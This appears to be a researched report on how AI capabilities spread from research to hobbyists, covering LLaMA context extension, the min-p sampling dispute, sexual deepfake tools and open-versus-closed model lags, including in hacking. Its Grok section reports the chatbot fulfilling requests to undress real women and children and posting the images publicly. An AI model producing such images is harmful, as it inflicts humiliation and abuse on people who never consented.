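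The change affects how the model keeps track of word order. LLaMA splits some of the numbers that represent a token into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The first pair turns by about 57 degrees per token and each later pair turns more slowly. The model judges how far apart two tokens are from the difference between their angles. In the 7B LLaMA, the slowest pair has turned only about 14 degrees by token 2,048. At token 8,192 it would reach 54 degrees, which the model never met in training, and the output turns to nonsense. Kaiokendev's solution was to shrink every position before computing the angles:

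*m′ = m × L ÷ L′*

Here *m* is the token's real position, *L* is the old limit and *L′* is the new one. With limits of 2,048 and 8,192, each position shrinks to a quarter of its value, so token 6,000 gets the angles of token 1,500, and no angle is larger than those in training. But neighbouring tokens now differ by a quarter of a position, which did not happen in training, so the model needs some fine-tuning to adjust to the new spacing.

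The same month, Chen and colleagues at Meta published *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023), which set out the same method formally and tested it up to 32,768 tokens. They described kaiokendev's post, which came from a home project, as concurrent work that they had learned about just before publishing. Later researchers credit both Chen and kaiokendev, as *PoSE* (2023) does.

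Others could check kaiokendev's work straight away. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Difference between this and 8k version?*, a user measured the perplexity of the adapter's 8K-token and 16K-token versions. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| Length of the text | 8K version | 16K version |
|---|---|---|
| 2K tokens | 7.54 | 7.31 |
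| 8K tokens | 7.78 | 7.80 |
| 16K tokens | 11.40 | 9.44 |

The 16K version was much better on the longest texts and no worse overall on shorter ones. The user suggested trying 32K or 64K next. This was an informal test and, as the user pointed out, low perplexity does not prove that a model can find a fact 10,000 tokens back.

The next improvements came from forums too. Shrinking all positions equally blurs the fast pairs, which the model uses to tell neighbouring tokens apart. Within days of the Meta paper, a Reddit post proposed slowing the pairs by different amounts. For a fourfold extension, the slowest pair turns at a quarter of its original speed, the fastest does not change, and the rest fall in between. According to EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, this worked better than simple shrinking without fine-tuning, but worse after fine-tuning. Somebody proposed a correction as a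 code change on GitHub. It leaves pairs unchanged if they complete more than 32 full turns within the old limit, slows them by the full factor if they complete less than one, and blends the two treatments for the rest. Another Reddit post suggested applying only as much rescaling as the current conversation needs.

*YaRN* (2023) combined the corrected version with a small adjustment to how sharply the model focuses on particular tokens. *PoSE* credits the idea in the first Reddit post to Peng and Quesnelle, two of YaRN's four developers, so some of the forum contributors were also researchers. DeepSeek and other laboratories later used YaRN in their models. Memory then became the limit for home users. At 8,192 tokens, the 7B LLaMA's stored intermediate results take about 4 GB, more than its weights take at four bits.

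### Min-p and the dispute over its evidence

Min-p, a rule for choosing the next token, went from hobbyists to a prominent academic conference on much weaker evidence. The runtime normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the probability the model gives it. Raising a setting called temperature evens out these probabilities and makes the text more surprising, but raising it too far lets in words that make no sense. To prevent this, runtimes usually remove unlikely tokens before picking. The common rule, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%. Min-p instead removes every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's.

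Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, illustrate the difference with a sentence about rainbows that should end with the refraction, reflection and dispersion of "light". The figures are percentages:

| Setting | "light" | "sunlight" | "water" | "sunshine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 98.3 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Temperature 3 | 34.4 | 8.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Temperature 3 with top-p | 38.2 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
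| Temperature 3 with min-p | 80.9 | 19.1 | removed | removed |

With min-p at 0.1, the cut-off is a tenth of 34.4%, or 3.44%, and the probability of "water" is just below that. When many words could come next, as in the middle of a fantasy story, the most likely token has a lower probability, so the cut-off is lower too and min-p keeps most of those words.

Baker devised the min-p sampling rule and shared it with hobbyists before anyone wrote a paper about it. In late 2023, *Min-P sampler implementation*, by kalomaze, Gerganov and cebtenzzre, added the rule to llama.cpp and switched it on by default at 0.05. The paper followed in July 2024. It received the 18th-highest reviewer score among 2025 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and the organisers chose it for a talk.

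In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) then reviewed the evidence and found problems in every part. In the main human test, 54 people rated stories from 1 to 10, and Nguyen and colleagues concluded that min-p beat top-p in all settings. But they had left out a third of the scores, those for plain sampling with no cut-off. They had also pooled all the settings into a single test, including a setting where top-p was so low that the stories were nearly identical.

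Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests, comparing min-p with each rival separately, at each temperature, on quality and on diversity. If the methods were equal and the tests independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one test would look significant at the usual 5% level, so they applied a stricter standard. Min-p passed only one test, for quality at temperature 3, where it scored 7.57 and plain sampling scored 6.83. Both scored higher at temperature 1, with 8.02 for min-p and 7.96 for plain sampling, so people who wanted the best stories would have done better to keep the temperature at 1.

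The results on standard tests have a similar weakness. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four possible answers, the small model Mistral 7B got 24.6% right with min-p at temperature 3 and 0.5% with top-p. Random guessing would get 25%. Min-p kept the model coherent enough to name an answer, which is useful, but the score does not show that it preserved any knowledge of science. On school maths problems, top-p at temperature 0.7 got the best result in the comparison.

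Schaeffer and colleagues reran the maths test on 18 versions of nine models, with the same number of attempts to find good settings for each method. Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reports that the choice of method made little difference for 15 versions and that top-p did best on the other three. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that the instructions had the wrong format for most of the models. With the format corrected, min-p came out ahead on two of Google's Gemma models and results for the rest hardly changed.

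In the version of their paper that the reviewers read, Nguyen and colleagues claimed that more than 54,000 GitHub projects used min-p and that these had 1.1 million stars. Schaeffer and colleagues added up the stars of eight leading language-model projects and got 453,000. The original figures came from searching GitHub for "min-p", which matches plenty of unrelated code. Nguyen and colleagues withdrew them, but one reviewer and the official overseeing the reviews had already cited them as a strength. The current version says that min-p is part of popular tools with a combined 667,000 stars. Schaeffer and colleagues compared an earlier form of this claim to publishing a book and taking credit for the library. Even an accurate count of min-p's users would have been poor evidence of its popularity, since llama.cpp applied it for people who had never heard of it.

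Nguyen and colleagues ran a second human study and say it supports them, but their critics read the same data the other way. Nguyen's group also cites independent tests, including one by Ilya Gusev in which min-p at temperature 1.5 scored 62 for creative writing, against 51.5 for plain sampling at temperature 1. Later work mostly favours the critics. *Control the Temperature* (2025) compared min-p with several older methods and found that they all traded quality against variety in about the same way. Researchers still find uses for min-p at high temperatures. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) tested a very small Qwen model with min-p and found that a temperature of 2.0 worked better than 1.5.

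The forum's public testing worked well for longer context but badly for the sampling method min-p. Anyone can see when a model has run out of context, because it produces nonsense. Whether one story is slightly better than another is a matter of taste, so judging that requires many readers who don't know which method produced each story. Home users who keep the temperature at 1 or below will probably notice no difference between min-p and top-p, but those who raise it to 2 to get stranger stories have good reason to use min-p.

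## How sexual deepfakes spread from a research method to mass use

Sexual deepfakes went through the same five steps as the harmless tools, often with the same programs and hubs. A sexual deepfake is a fake, AI-made image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual situation without their consent. Most of the victims are women. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes an earlier study in which 75 people spoke to researchers about sexual images that others had made or shared without consent. The harm went well beyond the initial distress and included isolation and a break with their former social lives. Some perpetrators also use the images for blackmail.

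### From Reddit posts to a desktop app

In late 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which he had replaced the performers' faces with celebrities' faces. In Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created as a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, the reporter who broke the story that December remembers how believable the videos looked. The neural networks he used came from published research, but using them still took some programming skill.

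By the middle of January 2018, members of the forums that had formed around the videos had built a desktop app that ran the same algorithm. According to a forum guide quoted by Sophos (2018), people could now make a deepfake "without the need to install Python and other dependencies or parse code". Ollama and LM Studio later removed the same steps for language models. The app contained no new science, and hobbyists produced it in a few weeks. The article also quotes a plan to let users download a ready-made network for a particular face from a public library and then press one button. Five years later, Civitai came close to being that library.

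Within about a year, sexual deepfakes had spread far beyond Reddit, and easily available apps could "strip" any woman in a photograph, as MIT Technology Review's *The year deepfakes went mainstream* (2020) describes. The harassment silenced one victim, an investigative journalist, for a time. An early undressing app worked only on women's bodies because its developer had trained it only on pictures of women, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026).

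Volunteers, including the contributors Widder and colleagues interviewed, maintained the face-swapping programs. Reddit closed the main forum in early 2018, and a dedicated site opened the same year. The site had 12 million monthly users by November 2023 and shut down in May 2025.

Even so, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that until 2022 a convincing fake took skill or a lot of time, and that the easier tools often gave poor results.

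### Image generators and adapters of real people

Two image generators released in 2022 were misused in very different ways. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April, kept the weights private, and filtered the training pictures and users' requests. Some sexual images got through, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion in August. Its licence terms and its filter for sexual images did little to restrain people who ran the model on their own computers.

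At first, abusers mostly made pictures of celebrities. Kamachee and colleagues argue that the last breakthrough towards widespread misuse was the software that followed the model's release, rather than the release itself. This software let people train the model on a new face and gave them simple interfaces. Ordinary photographs from social media or a school yearbook were then enough to make a deepfake, so almost anyone could become a target.

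In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", after checking that nearly all of them were meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. They found 34,439, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Four fifths were LoRA adapters. The total is plausible, since Wagner and Cetinic's figures imply about 33,000 adapters of real people on the same site.

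The tag covered people other than film stars. More than a thousand of the files also had an Instagram tag, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers on the platform.

In the second part of the study, Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 of the more heavily used models from the Stable Diffusion and Flux families on Civitai and Hugging Face. They read the names and descriptions by hand and found 2,083 models meant to depict real people, of which 2,008 (96%) depicted women. Ghosh and colleagues later quoted the 96% as if it applied to all of the nearly 35,000 files. The share across all the files is probably similar, because 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models depicted women, but nobody has checked the rest.

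It is much harder to tell how many of the files were meant for making sexual images. Hawkins and colleagues use "deepfake" for any picture of an identifiable person made without consent, sexual or not. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and fewer than 1% "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai did not allow sexual pictures of real people on its pages, but its rules then left room for adapters that could produce them, so uploaders had good reason to avoid explicit words. Some descriptions still mentioned sexual training pictures. The tags therefore understate how many models were meant for sexual images, though a model without such a tag may have been for harmless fan art.

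A small group supplied most of the files. Of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded a "Celebrity" model, about half had uploaded only one, and one had uploaded 975. Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the rise to Flux's better pictures and cheaper fine-tuning. By December, 44% of the Flux adapters they examined on Civitai depicted real people.

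Download counts are a poor guide to how many images people made. One person may download a file and never open it, while another makes thousands of pictures with it. The count also misses people who ran adapters on Civitai's own computers, and adapters that nobody published, such as one someone might make to create fake pictures of a classmate. Hawkins and colleagues did not make any images themselves, for ethical reasons, and they doubt that anyone could count the images others made, because so many people run the models on their own machines.

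### Paid requests on Civitai

Ghosh and colleagues studied demand instead of supply. They analyzed 4,847 bounties, or paid requests, dated from 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025. A language model sorted the bounties by theme, and one person checked every request that seemed to involve a real individual. This left 323 requests involving real people, or 6.7% of the total. Women were the subjects of 289 and men of 31. Actors were by far the largest group.

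Only 24 of the 323 requests were openly sexual. The method probably missed some, because the language model would not process explicit pictures and Ghosh and colleagues had to search the explicit requests by title and description alone. The other 299 were not necessarily harmless, since anyone who has an adapter made for an innocent-looking request can use it to make other kinds of pictures.

Civitai displayed a notice on some requests for a real person's likeness. The notice allowed only work-safe images and non-commercial use, and it gave the person depicted a way to ask for removal. It appeared on 85.6% of the non-sexual requests but on only 14 of the 24 sexual ones (58.3%). The sexual group is too small for a precise percentage, but chance would not easily explain the gap. Ghosh and colleagues could not see how the site decided which requests got the notice.

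Civitai banned bounties for depictions of real people in August 2024, but some still got through. A fifth of the people who requested real individuals posted 56% of those requests. In four cases, the requester claimed that the person was themselves or their spouse. One said so only after other users had questioned the request, and neither the site nor the other users could check.

### Services that ask no skill

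A person who uses an adapter has to install a program or at least learn how an image site works. Hosted "nudification" services, which turn an uploaded photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, require neither.

In July 2024, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues examined 20 popular nudification sites for their peer-reviewed study, *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025). They went through each site from the front page to account deletion and recorded what it offered. For ethical reasons they uploaded no photographs, so their results describe the features the sites advertised, not how well those features worked.

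Nineteen of the 20 services specialised in women. Nine offered to place the person in a sexual scene. Half said that the user needed the consent of the person in the photo, but only seven said so outside the terms of service, which few people read. Seven required the person in the photo to be an adult, but only in their terms of service. Six never asked users to confirm their own age.

Five of the sites also sold their best-paying customers automated access, which let other programs send photos and receive the results. A buyer could open a new service without running a model, so the number of sites can grow much faster than the number of people who know how to build one. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) reported over 200 dedicated services built on models that independent developers had released openly, and more than 1,700 people who made deepfakes for payment.

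The best traffic figures come from two counts. In September 2023 the research firm Graphika found that 34 providers had received over 24 million unique visitors in a month. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, found 181 sites, with an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month over that winter. It says these tools typically run on general-purpose open image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux.

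The two figures cannot be used to calculate a growth rate, because the teams searched differently and the later list also included general face-swapping and image-editing tools that lacked safeguards. The number of sites rose fivefold while the number of visitors rose by about two thirds, which suggests that the longer list added many small sites. Anyone who visited three sites is also counted three times. But the order of magnitude is probably right, and both lists left out bots inside messaging apps.

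Hosted tools and services for making sexual deepfakes also appeared in app stores and on a mainstream freelance site. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) cites investigations that found more than 100 nudification apps in Apple's and Google's app stores. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* examined 593 listings for sexual AI work on a well-known freelance site and found that 82.8% offered features that could produce deepfakes. About three quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025.

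The victims also came to include more people who were not famous. An adapter finds many users only if its subject is famous, which is one reason public hubs have so many adapters depicting actresses. A service that needs just a photo works equally well on a colleague or a former girlfriend. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied a board on the message site 4chan where people request such images, and found that 55.78% of the targets were not celebrities. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had some experience of one.

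New laws have not obviously reversed the trend. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that the number of posts and contributors in the AI section of one forum rose after the United States passed its takedown law in 2025.

### Video from 2025

Video generators reached a similar point in 2025. Kamachee and colleagues counted how often each of ten popular families of open-weight video models came up in sexual and non-sexual communities on Reddit and among the models and videos on Civitai. A few families dominated the sexual material, and one accounted for 94% of the sexual videos the researchers could count on Civitai.

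That figure is less damning than it sounds. The same family accounted for 91% of the non-sexual videos on Civitai, so people who made sexual videos there were mostly using the same models as everyone else. The evidence from Reddit is stronger, because the family's share of search results was two and a half times as large in the sexual communities as in the others. Both counts cover sexual videos in general, and Kamachee and colleagues assume that the models popular for these are also popular for fakes of real people. The assumption is reasonable, but they could not test it.

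Video may be shifting the abuse further towards private people. In the 4chan study, non-celebrities made up 60.26% of the people in videos, a higher share than among all targets. Children are also victims. In January 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online, reported that it had found about 265 times as many realistic AI videos of such abuse in 2025 as in 2024. The videos often showed real, recognisable children. The size of the increase suggests that the charity found only a handful in 2024. The increase also depends on how hard people searched, but better searching is unlikely to explain most of it.

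### Grok

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, is the clearest evidence that open weights are not the only cause of the spread of sexual deepfakes. xAI does not publish the weights of Grok's image generator. In December 2025 it added picture editing to Grok, which let users reply to a woman's photo on X and ask Grok to change it. Grok posted the result in the same thread.

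From late December, users flooded Grok with requests to undress women and children in real photos. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok had created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. It did so in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

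The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, made a higher estimate of about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, including some 23,000 of children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated in that period, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised.

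The sample is so large that chance could shift the 65% by less than a percentage point. The definition of "sexualised" is a bigger source of uncertainty, and the total appears to include pictures of people who had consented or did not exist. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 sexualised images an hour, but the 3 million total implies a higher average of about 11,400 an hour. The teams must have counted different things, so the total can't be stated much more precisely than "millions".

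X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added further restrictions on 14 January, though the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted over 428,000 posts between November and the start of April that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance, most of them before 11 January. Users still posted about 33,000 such requests in February and 15,000 in March, but the Institute had the impression that Grok was no longer complying.

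Between 19 February and 27 March, Fontana and colleagues collected 2 million public conversations with Grok and examined the 50,041 in which it had made an image they could still retrieve. A vision model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexual images made on request. One of the researchers checked every flagged case and confirmed 1,526. In 57 of them, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. The remaining 1,469, or 2.94% of the conversations examined, were probably non-consensual.

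The 65% and 3% figures can't be compared directly, because the first covers any sexualised picture, while the second counts only cases where someone requested such a picture, received one, and the person in it looks real. The restrictions probably helped, but fading news coverage may also have reduced the number of requests.

Fontana and colleagues also had a record of who made the requests, which the other studies lacked. The 1,526 cases came from 839 accounts, about 4% of all accounts that had requested an image. Nine accounts were responsible for a fifth of the cases. About 81% of the people targeted looked feminine. The software classed 23% as private individuals, but that share is a rough estimate because the software agreed with human reviewers on a person's public role only about half the time.

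Before systems like this, an abuser had to find a tool, supply a photo, make the image and then post it somewhere else. On X, they could do all of this with one public reply. The reply also showed the image to the victim and her followers, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that public humiliation was a common motive.

A company can cause abuse on this scale without publishing any weights, as happened with Grok. DALL-E 2 was also a closed service but did not lead to such abuse. The difference came largely from what each company allowed. A company that runs its own model can change what it allows within days, as X did, though imperfectly. Stability AI could not recall Stable Diffusion once it had released the weights.

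### Which step added the most abusers

No one has counted the people who make sexual deepfakes, and each of the available figures counts something else:

| Step | Period | Best available count | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swapping code and app | 2017–2018 | None | How many people used either |
| Adapters of real people on Civitai | November 2022 to December 2024 | 14.9 million downloads, or about 570,000 a month | How many were for sexual images, and how many images people made |
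| 34 nudification providers | September 2023 | 24 million visitors in a month | How many visitors made an image |
| 181 nudification sites | December 2025 to March 2026 | 40.1 million visitors a month | The same, and how far visitors overlap |
| Grok on X | 29 December 2025 to 9 January 2026 | About 3 million sexualised images | How many people asked, and whether the subjects agreed |

Hosted services are the most likely reason sexual deepfakes reached mass use. If one in 40 of their visitors in September 2023 had made an image, that would be 600,000 people, more than the average monthly downloads of "Celebrity" models. Probably far fewer people downloaded those models than the download count suggests, since collectors take many files, and some of those people had no sexual purpose. Hosted services also reach people who would never have installed anything. *New Study Examines Features and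 Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps* (Bernard, 2025) describes them as tools for unskilled users, who often need only one photo of a face.

But hosting was only part of the cause. Undressing apps already existed about a year after the first Reddit posts, when the models behind them were much weaker. When Graphika made its count, 13 months after Stable Diffusion's release, it found that spam links to such services on sites including Reddit and X had risen by more than 2,000% since the start of 2023. Easy services that made poor pictures had a limited audience, as did good models that few people could run. Services that were easy to use and ran good models drew a large one, which fits Hugging Face's account of how models spread.

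The two effects can't be separated by timing, because better models, cheaper adaptation and new services all arrived within about a year. Reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children that involved generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, but they cover everything from images to written guides for grooming children and don't record which kind of tool the offender used.

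The number of images can also grow faster than the number of abusers. On X a few accounts produced a large share of the cases, and on Civitai one uploader supplied nearly a thousand models. A skilled person with a home computer may make more images in a week than hundreds of casual visitors to a website, and would appear in none of these counts. Operators of hosted services have records of how many customers made how many pictures, but little reason to publish them. Outsiders could count requests, images and accounts together on X only because Grok answered in public.

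## Predicting how fast a capability will spread

Nearly six years passed between the first sexual deepfakes on Reddit and the first count showing millions of visitors to nudification sites. LLaMA went from Meta's announcement to a program for laptops in two weeks. The two cases differ so much partly because they cover different stretches of the route, which contains five lags:

1. from a closed model to an open-weight model that matches it
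2. from that open-weight model to one small enough for a home computer
3. from a model's release to its first working conversion
4. from the first conversion to the first easy tool
5. from the first easy tool to wide use

Researchers have measured the first two lags several times. Dates from past cases give a rough idea of the next two. The fifth is the hardest to forecast because it depends on how many people want the capability.

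### From closed models to open weights

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026 it used the ECI to estimate that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. To calculate the lag, it took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the last date when the leading model at the time was not significantly better.

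This test is generous to the open model. Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind by the stricter rule.

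Epoch AI earlier estimated the gap at three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The rise to four months is smaller than the difference between the two rules, so it is weak evidence that the gap is growing.

Mozilla's estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months uses a different measure, the evaluator METR's figures for the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In Mozilla's fit, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months is therefore 0.8 of a doubling, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. If the best closed model manages 12 hours, the best open one manages about seven. Mozilla also found that the length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but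 this seems unlikely because Epoch's estimates show no such narrowing since 2023.

The lag in hacking skills is probably longer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two open-weight models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

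The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack without help. On one of them, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this result because it had fewer networks than tasks. A model may also stall halfway because it lacks persistence rather than hacking skill.

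Other estimates fall in or near the same range. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind the first closed model to match or exceed its score on the Intelligence Index. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months on offensive hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer figures, one for hacking and one for working out from photographs how furniture fits together.

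| Source | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 only, June 2026 | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Length of task, September 2026 | 4.4 |
| AISI | Separate hacking tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 5 |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks, July 2026 | almost 7 for GLM-5.2 |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Offensive hacking tasks, 2026 | 5.7 |
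| Epoch AI | Hacking benchmarks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 |

The shorter lags mostly come from well-known general benchmarks and the longer ones from specialised tests. Epoch suggests this may be because open-weight developers tune their models harder for public benchmarks, since these models tend to do worse on private ones. Closed laboratories also hold back some of their strongest models, so the true gap is probably longer than any of these figures. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, rightly objects that a single number doesn't show which abilities lag. A forecaster would do better to assume a lag of about four months for ordinary chat and programming and six or seven months for an unusual skill.

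An average lag can also be a poor predictor after a sudden jump in capability. In April 2026, AISI saw two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, make some of the largest gains in hacking ability since its tests began. It warns that its lag estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat those gains. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, so open models would need about a year to match it, not six months, if they keep to their usual pace. GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's hacking index in October, was out by August. With a lag of six to seven months, it matched closed models from February or earlier, before the jump.

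### From open weights to a home computer

In its latest estimate for home hardware, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open model that fits on one top gaming card matches the best closed models from six to twelve months earlier. That gap is counted from the closed model's release, so it already includes the time open models take to catch up with closed ones.

Epoch compared trends on four measures and found that small open models lagged the best models by an average of 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two sets of difficult questions, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. The LM Arena figure may be closest to what users notice, because small models are more likely to have been tuned for particular benchmarks than for winning votes. But small open models were gaining 125 points a year on LM Arena, against 80 for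 the best models, so that gap was closing.

The result depends partly on how long a conversation has to fit in memory. Epoch allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter, which is typical of four-bit files, plus 6.6 GiB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for other software. (A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.) That leaves room for roughly 40 billion parameters on a 32 GB card. But models that reason at length can produce 20,000 tokens. A conversation that long needs 15 GiB, which lowers the limit to about 25 billion parameters. People who use a model for long tasks therefore wait longer for a capability than Epoch's figure suggests.

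Epoch's later scores allow a rough update. Qwen3.5 35B, a mixture-of-experts model that fits on such a card at four bits, scored 144.9 on the ECI when it appeared on 25 February 2026. According to Epoch AI, closed models passed that score ten months earlier, on 16 April 2025, with OpenAI's o3. A much larger open model, Qwen3 235B, had passed it by 25 July 2025. Open-weight models therefore took about three months to reach o3's level, and it took about seven more for a model that fits on a home card to do so.

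These scores are for one model, which a company hosted at full precision. The uncertainty range for Qwen3.5 35B runs from 141 to 151, which is wide enough to change the estimate by several months. Still, ten months is consistent with Epoch's older range.

In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted in mid-2026 that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on a single 32 GB card in roughly 18 months, or around the end of 2027. Epoch's range gives an earlier date. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from March 2026, on the Intelligence Index, so a home model should reach that level between September 2026 and March 2027.

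The early end of that range has almost certainly passed without a match. GLM-5.2 was nine points below the leading closed model in June, and the best single-card model was still 23 points below the leader in September. Osman's date looks cautious, but it's a safer guide than the benchmark trend for anyone planning to buy hardware.

### Three capabilities from start to finish

Comparing the dates shows which step was slowest and how that has changed. Each figure in brackets is the time since the previous dated step.

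| Step | Making pictures from text | Writing at GPT-3's level | A score of 145 on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | April 2022, DALL-E 2 | June 2020, GPT-3 | April 2025, o3 |
| Open weights | August 2022, Stable Diffusion (4 months) | February 2023, LLaMA (32 months) | By July 2025, Qwen3 235B (3 months) |
| Small enough for home | Same release | Same release | February 2026, Qwen3.5 35B (7 months) |
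| First conversion | Not needed | March 2023, llama.cpp (2 weeks) | Probably within days |
| First easy tool | August 2022, the web interface (days) | By July 2023, Ollama and LM Studio (up to 4 months) | Already available |
| Sign of wide use | By November 2023, Civitai has 10 million monthly visitors (15 months) | Early 2025, Llama leads open model families in downloads (about 18 months) | March 2026, 2.1 million downloads in two weeks |

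The hobbyists' own steps, conversion and packaging, were not the slowest stage in any of the three cases. For Stable Diffusion, the slowest stage was reaching wide use, which took 15 of the 19 months. For LLaMA, it was the wait for open weights of that quality. For the 2026 model, it was the seven months before a model that fit on a home graphics card matched the ability of a large open model. Conversion and packaging took at most about four months for LLaMA, or less if KoboldCpp counts as an easy tool, and by 2026 the tools were ready before the model was.

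The bottom row is the weakest because its figures measure different things (website visits, a model family's rank and downloads), and each date is when somebody published a figure, not when wide use began. The Llama downloads were also mostly of later, better versions. The 2.1 million downloads of Qwen3.5 35B show a fast start, but they include automated downloads, and two weeks is too short to tell who kept using it.

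### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why capabilities spread even when nobody gives them away. Better chips provide more computation per dollar, and better methods need less computation for the same result. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

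"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" describes two effects of cheaper compute and more efficient algorithms. The access effect is that a given capability gets cheaper, so more people can train a model that has it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which helps the largest developers too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability would cost $200 million to train today and that training efficiency doubles every year. A company with a $100 million budget could afford to train it in one year. A smaller firm with $10 million would need a twentyfold improvement and have to wait 4.3 years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 would have to wait 14.3 years. But by the time the smaller firm can afford it, the large company's $100 million will buy as much training as $2 billion does today, ten times what the capability requires. Everyone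 eventually gains access, but the relative gap in training power stays the same. In practice, the leaders also raise their budgets, which widens the gap.

If any firm that can afford the training publishes its model's weights, hobbyists need only a computer that can run the model. They don't have to wait the other 13 years until they can afford to train it themselves. This is why the first lag lasts months rather than decades. Its length depends on how soon the first developer willing to publish can afford the training, so a policy change at two or three companies could lengthen it considerably.

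Pilz and colleagues add that the leaders lose their advantage when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one hardly matters. Fake photographs probably have such a ceiling too, because a picture only has to look real. In hacking, attackers and defenders compete directly, so a small lead can still decide the outcome. A six-month lag is therefore a better guide to the danger from open models in hacking than in image-making, where a model several years old may be good enough.

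Hobbyists benefit from both effects without training anything, because the open models that run on their existing laptops keep improving and hosted models have become much cheaper. By Mozilla's count, the lowest price for a hosted model of GPT-4's quality fell about 60-fold in 45 months, halving roughly every seven and a half months.

### Adoption curves and their ceilings

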